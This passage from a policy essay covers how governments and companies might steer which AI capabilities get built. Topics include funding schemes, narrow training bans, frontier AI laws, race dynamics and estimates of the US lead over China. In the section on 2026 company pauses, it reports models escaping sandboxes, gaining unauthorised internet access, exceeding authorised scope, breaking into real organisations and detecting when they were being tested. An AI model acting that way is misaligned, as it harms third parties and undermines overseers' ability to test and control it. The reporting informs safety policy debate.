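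Critics say that this was capability research under another name. People prefer cleverer answers, so a model trained to please them is partly trained to be clever. Ren and colleagues also report the complaint that the method mostly serves "business alignment", such as better summaries and code. In their data, scores for pleasing people correlated with general capability about as strongly as ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another.

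Defenders distinguish what a system can do from how easily someone can direct it. A powerful model that doesn't follow instructions is dangerous, and human feedback helps correct that. They add that a system's skills might carry over to a new situation when its good behaviour doesn't, so researchers have to work on behaviour separately.

The correlations show that people prefer capable models, but not how much the feedback training contributed to the capability. Settling the dispute would require comparing the same model before and after the training. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training scored higher than many chat models at pleasing people, which suggests that much of the score comes from pre-training. They also found that chat models were worse than base models at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. On this evidence, the feedback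 training probably added less to models' underlying abilities than critics claim.

Its commercial effect was probably larger. The public will pay for a model that follows instructions, and the revenue helps fund the next model. But companies would have wanted such a product even without safety researchers' help, and nobody knows how much sooner it arrived because of them.

Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that making models bigger won't solve, such as sycophancy. This is sensible, but a project that also advances dangerous capabilities can still be worth doing if it speeds up the protection more than the danger.

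### Programming without AI research

Programming and AI research are the hardest pair of capabilities to separate, and perhaps the most important. Companies want models that program very well, and many people who worry about AI would accept such models if they couldn't be used to build their own successors. But much of AI research is programming, and code that trains a neural network looks a lot like other code.

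A developer could still filter papers and discussions about machine learning from the training data, and avoid giving the model practice at designing experiments. The filtering experiments above dealt with biology, medicine and weapons, so they are only indirect evidence that this would work. Knowledge of recent training methods is probably easy enough to remove. The general skill of forming a hypothesis, testing it and fixing what went wrong is harder to remove, because good programmers use it every day. These omissions would also make the model considerably less useful to the many customers who use AI to write their own machine-learning software.

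Claude agents that worked on alignment failures in 2026 did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas. This is evidence against a clean separation between programming ability and research ability. An agent that programs well and can read the literature may need little research judgment, at least when a computer can score the result.

Even if a developer could build a model that programs well but lacks other research skills, the model could still speed up research substantially. Suppose that programming takes 60% of the time in a research project, and that AI does it ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.06, or 46% of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. A model that could do the whole project ten times as fast would speed up research tenfold, so leaving out the other skills would prevent most of the acceleration.

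The bigger difficulty is that a filter would have to keep the capability from the developer's own staff. Filtering can hinder a criminal who has no good data and little expertise. But the people best placed to automate AI research work for the developer, which has the weights, the chips and every document it filtered out. They could give the model the removed papers while it works, or train a second version on them for internal use.

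A company could therefore sell a model that programs very well but contains little knowledge of AI research. This might slow AI research by its customers and by anyone who stole the weights, but it would not slow the company's own research unless the company wanted it to. For this reason, proposals to restrict automated AI research usually concern how companies use their models and chips, not what knowledge the models contain.

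## What can governments do to change what gets built?

A developer that has the weights, chips and training data will leave a capability out only if it wants to. Governments can change what developers want by paying for some capabilities and forbidding or penalising others.

### Paying for effort or for results

Governments can fund attempts to develop something through grants, or they can pay only for success. One way to pay for success is a prize. Another is an advance market commitment, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a stated price, if somebody makes it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines suited to poor countries, and the vaccines reached more than 150 million children over the next decade. Companies had nearly finished developing them, though, so the money mostly paid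 for factories. It is less clear how well such a promise would work for something nobody knows how to make.

Suppose a tool for detecting engineered viruses would cost £40 million to develop. A company will accept a £40 million grant however poor its chances are. If the government instead promises £80 million for a working tool, that promise is worth £40 million on average to a company with a 50% chance of success, but only £16 million to one with a 20% chance, which will stay out. Companies then have to judge their own chances, which they usually know better than officials do. But they have to find the £40 million themselves, which a university laboratory can't do, and officials have to define success precisely enough that nobody can collect the money for a useless tool.

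Prizes suit problems with a clear test of success. Zero-knowledge proofs, for example, could let a company prove which AI model produced an output without revealing anything else, but computing them takes far too long. IFP cites an industry-funded competition, ZPrize, that paid over $4 million to people who made such proofs faster. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3-fold to 11.3-fold, with a 150-fold gain in one category. Writing a test for whether an AI gives good policy advice would be much harder.

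Governments can also provide compute. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 AI chips. That is far too few to train a frontier model, but whoever allocates time on the machine decides which smaller projects go ahead. The agents that tested alignment methods in August needed one chip for half an hour per attempt, so Isambard-AI could in principle run about 259,000 attempts a day.

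Governments can make a risky product worth developing by promising to buy it. Through a $2.5 billion programme, the US Department of Energy promises to buy capacity on new power lines that might otherwise be uneconomic. The programme has supported nearly 1,000 miles of lines. IFP wants a federal health agency to make similar promises for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

Much public support for AI aims to speed up development rather than steer it. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for global dominance in AI. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists grants and procurement schemes among the plan's results. Such funding may bring more AI sooner without changing which capabilities come first.

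### Two British programmes

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said at the time that alignment was progressing too slowly compared with AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The fund grew to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It backed 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 per project. DIGIT reported that the fund could also offer up to £5 million of cloud computing.

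The Alignment Project shows that a government can attract outside money to a neglected field. But OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed, so some researchers are studying flaws in their funders' products. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the research.

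The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has a larger programme called *Safeguarded AI*, with a budget of £59 million, running from 2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to build "gatekeepers" for AI. If an AI system proposed a way to run a power grid, for example, a gatekeeper would let the plan through only with a mathematical guarantee about its safety. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

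Part of the plan was an £18 million competition to train specialised AI for this work. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect AI companies to produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA later dropped another planned competition, for uses in physical systems. His successor, Nora Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

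The programme moved the £18 million to open-source tools for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Its first target is cybersecurity. Results so far are modest. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled those supply chains, and begun testing its tools with companies.

Subsidizing a tool makes it available only slightly sooner if companies would soon build it anyway, as ARIA's change of plan illustrates. Public money achieves more when it funds things that companies need but don't expect to profit from, which may include a shared set of proof-checking tools.

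### Forbidding only the most dangerous training

In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished research note published by Forethought in January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes combining subsidies with a narrow ban. Existing proposals for an international AI project would usually give it control of all frontier training. He objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous.

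MacAskill's international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that both use more than a set amount of compute and aim at certain capabilities. Those capabilities are substantially automating AI research or chip design, and producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train a huge model for medical diagnosis. He worries most about automated research because he thinks it could make progress so fast that people would have no time to deal with the other dangers.

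MacAskill describes two ways to run the system. In one, a company needs permission for any run above the compute limit, and gets it if the company is trusted, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to automate AI research. In the other, nobody needs permission, but it is illegal to build a model above the limit that substantially improves the automation of AI research. He considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier.

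Few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could test each model at intervals during training or even work inside the company. Close inspection also reduces the fine needed to deter cheating. Suppose a company would gain $50 billion from a forbidden model if nobody noticed. If inspectors have a 90% chance of stopping the model before it profits, a $6 billion fine makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is only 20%, the fine has to exceed $200 billion. Few companies could pay that, which is a reason to add the penalties MacAskill suggests, such as prison or a ban on further training.

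Governments would meanwhile fund what MacAskill calls "artificial wisdom": AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation and rapid teaching. They could use grants, prizes and advance market commitments, or have the international project build the tools. MacAskill thinks companies would accept this approach more readily than a general ban because they could keep doing profitable frontier research.

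MacAskill himself worries that the ban's list might miss a dangerous capability, or that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. A rule about what companies aim to build also would not have stopped Mythos Preview, because Anthropic didn't set out to train a model that could hack. A rule about results avoids this problem but might cover nearly every better programming model, since programming is hard to separate from AI research. MacAskill replies that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it. But a court can usually ask whether the accused lied, whereas an honest developer may not know what a model can do until training is well under way.

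The international project's inspectors would also need oversight, because the project would be enforcing its own monopoly on the training forbidden to companies. In Forethought's companion note *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill favours putting a coalition of democratic countries in control, partly so that no single country ends up in charge of superintelligence.

### Moving resources once a threshold is crossed

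IFP proposes keeping the training legal while preparing for the possibility that automated research becomes dangerous. The federal testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would consult AI companies, chip makers and independent testers, then write guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk.

IFP gives several thresholds purely as illustrations. One would be crossed if models started improving faster than a set rate. Others would be crossed if an AI found an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or made it possible to produce an effective biological weapon for less than a set sum. Another would be crossed if misaligned models caused more than a set amount of harm.

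If companies crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging them to move staff and compute away from the risky research. They could use these resources to make models safer, strengthen society's defences, or serve customers and develop new applications. IFP points out that AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

Moving a fifth of a company's capability research compute to safety research could triple the compute used for safety. Gan assumes that a company uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, so the move would change those shares to 40% and 15%. Chips are easy to reassign, but experienced safety researchers are scarce, so companies might prefer to use the chips to serve customers, which IFP would also allow. They could later spend the earnings on the research that the threshold was meant to slow.

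CAISI would propose the thresholds, but IFP thinks only elected leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a large shift. IFP doesn't settle how to persuade a reluctant company. It suggests, among other things, that CAISI subsidise compute for companies' alignment teams. On the $84 million budget that IFP considers a minimum, these subsidies would be tiny compared with the value of being first to automate AI research.

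Another weakness is that a limit on further research triggered by an AI helping to make a biological weapon, or causing a certain amount of harm, comes too late to prevent that harm. A threshold for the speed of progress could give earlier warning, but it relies on measurements that companies mostly keep private. IFP would rely on companies to publish most of these voluntarily, though it would also place CAISI staff inside the companies. In IFP's worst case, jumps as large as the one to Mythos might happen every week or even every day. A government that took a month to respond would then be at least four jumps behind, so the guidelines would have to be ready beforehand.

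### What existing law covers

By December 2026, most laws on frontier AI covered how companies manage and disclose risk and barely addressed which capabilities they should develop.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Influence on what they train |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the largest models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Indirect, through the duty to reduce risk |
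| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Indirect, plus a plan for public compute |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Indirect |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntarily let officials vet models before release | Little, because training is mostly finished |
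| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntarily adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight | Left to each company |

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest enforcement of these. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the market. The Act also bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. These bans influence which products companies make, but they don't stop a general model from having the underlying ability.

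A law that requires developers to reduce risk can change how they train models. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might remove virology papers from its training data. But it might also satisfy a regulator by putting a filter on the finished model, which is usually easier and sacrifices less capability. Unless the law specifies the method, developers have good reason to build the capability and then restrict access to it.

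California's SB 53 leaves even more to the companies, which set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer breaks the rules it has published for itself. One part of the law does address what kind of AI gets built, by planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute for research on safe and equitable AI, but this depends on funding from the legislature. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

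These laws also require less disclosure than one might expect. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The federal government collected some information about frontier development in 2024, using emergency powers under the Defense Production Act. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

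Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets federal officials spend up to a month examining the most advanced models for security risks before release (Newsday, 2026). Companies don't have to take part, and the government has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September a group of organisations asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While it remains confidential, outsiders can't tell which capabilities officials test for or what results would worry them.

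Three weeks later Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

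The accord could still prevent accidents, since its controls are meant to stop models from hacking systems by mistake. But an auditor could correctly report that a company had excellent controls on a capability that almost nobody outside the company wanted it to build.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports from developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws. Companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that they would halt training above 10²⁵ operations until a federal review system was working and permanently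 ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

A compute limit is a crude way to choose capabilities, because it applies equally to models for designing vaccines and models for designing weapons, and it becomes less effective as training methods improve. But the Sanders and Casar bills would at least regulate what companies may build. Both were still in committee. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for frontier AI laws, but considers their scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

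### Would officials choose badly?

Both sides of this dispute can cite ARIA's experience. Within two years, its specialists misjudged which capabilities companies would develop without public money. But they noticed the mistake and redirected the £18 million before awarding it. Dalrymple credits ARIA with letting its programme directors change course before they have complete information, and few public bodies give their staff that much freedom.

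A mistaken law can be hard to undo. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objects to a proposed federal law that would override state AI rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). If officials are likely to make mistakes, they have reason to prefer measures they can reverse quickly, and to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a grant.

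Even Fist, Khan and colleagues, who design such policies, share this worry. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the shorter version of IFP's report, they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They recommend starting with measures that cost little or remain useful even if automated research proves harmless, such as better cyber defences. This is a good approach to spending on protection, but it leaves open what a government should do if a threshold is crossed and the evidence is still disputed.

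### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A £2 million compliance programme is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns £20 billion, but 20% for one that earns £10 million. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, warns that inconsistent state laws could cause smaller businesses to withdraw some services.

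Legislators have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would cover only those that can afford an enormous training run. The objection is stronger against MacAskill's permission system, because a large company that has worked with inspectors for years will earn their trust more easily than a newcomer. The objection also applies to the White House accord, since the companies that signed it will meet regularly to set standards for their own industry.

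Subsidies can have the opposite effect if they go to newcomers. The Alignment Project made grants as small as £50,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI but can pay for a university researcher.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should mainly build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose "nonproliferation", or trying to limit who can develop and obtain powerful AI.

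Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as an example. A model that writes a persuasive email doesn't have the information needed to determine whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. An email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it. They therefore want most defences placed where attacks occur. They also think restrictions make society more fragile. If only a few companies hold a capability, one failure can have very wide effects, and when the capability eventually spreads, few other people will know how to defend against it.

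Most of this argument concerns limits, but it also supports government efforts to get some capabilities built, because resilience often requires protective capabilities that the market neglects. IFP wants a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software, with free compute for the defenders. It also suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. It thinks stronger defences would let companies automate more of their research before anyone needed to slow them down.

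But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. IFP estimates that Chinese organisations will be able to deploy a model like Mythos widely by the end of 2026. That left the United States about four months to prepare from the date of the estimate, too little time to finish a three-year repair programme. If AI improves quickly, defenders need restrictions to give them time, even if those restrictions eventually fail.

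The case for relying on resilience is weakest in biology. IFP argues that attackers mainly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, whereas defenders need factories, stockpiles and ventilation systems, which AI can't build nearly as quickly. Nobody can install new ventilation in millions of buildings as fast as a software company can send a repair to millions of computers, which it can do overnight. IFP wants the government to spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early, maintain stocks of respirators, and test ways of cleaning indoor air. It also wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, which is itself a restriction.

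## Can one company or country steer while its rivals do not?

Governments and companies that hold back from developing an AI capability have to consider what their rivals will do. They and their rivals might all be better off if everyone held back, yet each might develop it for fear of being the only one that doesn't.

### When racing pays

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this as a game between two countries. Each can either hold back or race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the countries. Only the order of the numbers in each column matters much.

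| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After the paper's criticisms | If racing alone is dangerous too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by holding back.

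Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes war more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring dominance. The loser might be only slightly behind, steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a cautious government would still race, because racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races.

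The last column shows the case where racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner may lose control of its own system. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If a race would probably end in human extinction, holding back could be better even if the rival races, because domination by the rival is less bad than extinction.

Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much being first is worth, how dangerous it is to hurry, and how likely rivals are to hold back if they see others doing so. Verification is important because rivals must be able to see that others are holding back.

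### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice within three months. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused this training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran. OpenAI paused again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

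During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped.

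OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

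These pauses are weak evidence that companies will hold back when doing so helps their rivals. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has good reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do. OpenAI went ahead with releasing GPT-6 Astra, where the danger was harder to demonstrate. Outside testers had found that the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI before the release that they couldn't determine whether it was safe (Rodriguez 2026, in a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours).

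Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is closer to deliberate pacing and a better test of whether a company can slow down alone. Such a delay may soon set a company back further than it does now. As Rodriguez points out, a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do three months of research in that month, the same pause would put the company three months behind.

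### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors' behavior in their safety policies. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its policy in 2025 so that it may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without such requirements. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

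A company has some reason to include such a clause, because if a rival is already selling a dangerous capability, holding back loses customers without making the public much safer. But the clauses are weakest in a close race, when restraint matters most. If two companies are level, neither has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not make either pause. OpenAI's clause lets the least careful competitor lower the standard for everyone else, and doesn't oblige OpenAI to become stricter when a competitor does.

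A promise to match a rival's precautions would be more useful, because it would let one company's restraint spread. The nearest example came in September, after Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating it globally. Anthropic committed to the first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators can report whether a company is careful, but their presence doesn't slow its development of AI.

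The Brussels Times lists Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among those who endorsed Amodei's call, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, among those who resisted it. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can sometimes delay alone, but not that it would do so for long while others gained on it. Nvidia sold chips to the firms that would be slowing down. There are commercial interests among the call's supporters too, since a company near the front loses less from a slowdown that binds everyone.

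Meta's leaders don't all seem to agree. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay urging AI researchers to depart from the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* had already said that no company or country could easily slow down alone. According to The Decoder, its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, as well as ordinary employees. All three leaders have a lot of influence over what their companies train, so their signatures support the view that competition constrains even those in charge. But they also have an interest in describing the problem as one that only governments can solve. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies voluntarily design the arrangements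 before the government stepped in.

### How much of the American lead would a slowdown cost?

Even if every American company agreed to slow down, Chinese companies might not. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in late 2026 that China was six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

The larger figure is based mostly on compute. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese counterparts, which IFP estimates should give them a lead of about 13 months. This is consistent with the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, in which effective compute grows elevenfold a year and so takes just under 14 months to grow sixteenfold. IFP then estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of the lead by distilling American models.

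ChinaTalk thinks that following helps somewhat more than this and compares it to cycling close behind another rider. A follower can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months later, copy methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. In an example Epoch AI gives from outside this rivalry, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although Google DeepMind had published limited information about it.

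ChinaTalk's first scenario restricts what American companies can use, such as compute or automated research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability requires multiplying compute. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. The table uses this rate to show how a cut in American compute might affect the lead.

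| American compute kept | Advantage over China | Lead if China couldn't follow | Lead if following is worth 6.5 months | Lead if following is worth half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The United States would still lead if it took the drastic step of giving up half its compute. Giving up three-quarters might end the lead, depending on how the benefit of following the leader changes as the gap narrows, which nobody has measured. The effect also depends on whether the cut happens only once. If American compute stayed frozen while China's doubled every year, the 13-month compute advantage would disappear in four years.

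In the second scenario, American companies keep building at the same speed but hold finished models back for longer. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and Chinese companies can match it seven months after its release. They would catch up in August if the company released it at once, or the following February if it waited until July. ChinaTalk estimates that they would have taken about that long without any help. The true gap would grow from seven months to about 13, though American customers would wait six months for each model.

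This works only if public release is what lets Chinese companies follow. Holding a model back doesn't stop spies, departing employees or rumours.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The size of the gap depends on the measure. ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. But NDTV reports that the UK AI Security Institute found leading open-weight Chinese models were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

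Another common figure is less alarming than it looks. The Next Web (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" by March 2026. This compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on a site where people choose between two models' answers. Only the difference between scores matters in this kind of rating system, and a difference of 39 points means that people should prefer the higher-scoring model about 56% of the time. This is little evidence of how the two compare on long research tasks.

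All these figures are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A government deciding whether to slow down needs the second figure, which is a forecast.

New restrictions should make that forecast longer. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, the United States could give up almost half of its compute without changing the ratio of US to Chinese compute.

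US curbs on overseas computing are unlikely to cut China off from advanced chips entirely. Its largest companies have stockpiled chips, and middlemen may find data centres in other countries. Still, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship could slip into 2027 and that Moonshot's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months.

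American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic has early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. If these measures work, China will fall further behind. But delaying releases will then do less to slow China, because it will be learning less from each release.

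ChinaTalk's optimistic conclusion is weakest on coding, where it thinks China has copied most successfully and is closest to the United States. In February, Anthropic linked about 16 million exchanges to Chinese distillation, and 13 million of them came from one company's campaign, which focused on coding by AI agents. Even when an agent's reasoning is hidden, Chinese developers can see its actions and run its code to check that it works. The United States could therefore have a comfortable lead on average but a much smaller one in coding, the capability that matters most for automating research and finding software flaws.

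### The case against slowing first

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Trump also opposes slowing down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). The best argument for this view is that if AI is about to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months at that point could grow into years, and a country that had slowed down might never catch up. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, worries that China locks in gains each time it distils a generation of American models, just as AI approaches this point.

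China may also be reluctant to stop. The Brussels Times argues that China's models are catching up and that it is adding electricity much faster than the United States, so agreeing to a slowdown would limit its progress just as its advantages were growing. On this view, American restraint would give China time to use those advantages.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China's advantages in electricity, data and talent would matter much during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Its data advantage is also weaker than it looks, because companies increasingly improve their models through specialised practice in post-training. Chinese researchers aren't returning home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions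 in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

Qian mainly objects that nobody will say how large a lead is enough. Amodei accepts pacing only within the American lead, and people in Washington told Qian they would be more comfortable with pacing once the lead grew. But if they keep finding reasons to want a larger lead, pacing will never start. Her objection is a good reason to ask supporters of conditional pacing for a number, though it doesn't prove that the present lead is large enough.

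Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country that races because it fears its rival will race can cause the rival to do so, by giving it more reason to think it must. In 2025 they didn't believe a race had begun, partly because talent still moved between countries and many leading models had open weights. The November chip controls make that view harder to maintain. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, the case that worries their opponents most.

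Such certainty about China would be a mistake, because its leaders have evidently been willing to restrain their own companies for domestic reasons, though they became less willing when growth slowed and they felt behind. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government allowed rapid growth with little regulation from 2017, cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, and then loosened its restrictions to help the economy.

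A country could also try to deter its rival. Under one proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly and, if necessary, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a nuclear war. Deterrence would also do little to stop the development of better algorithms, which may eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

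### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might think the US government had ordered an attack. The channel was not yet operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

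Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in the written statements. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough.

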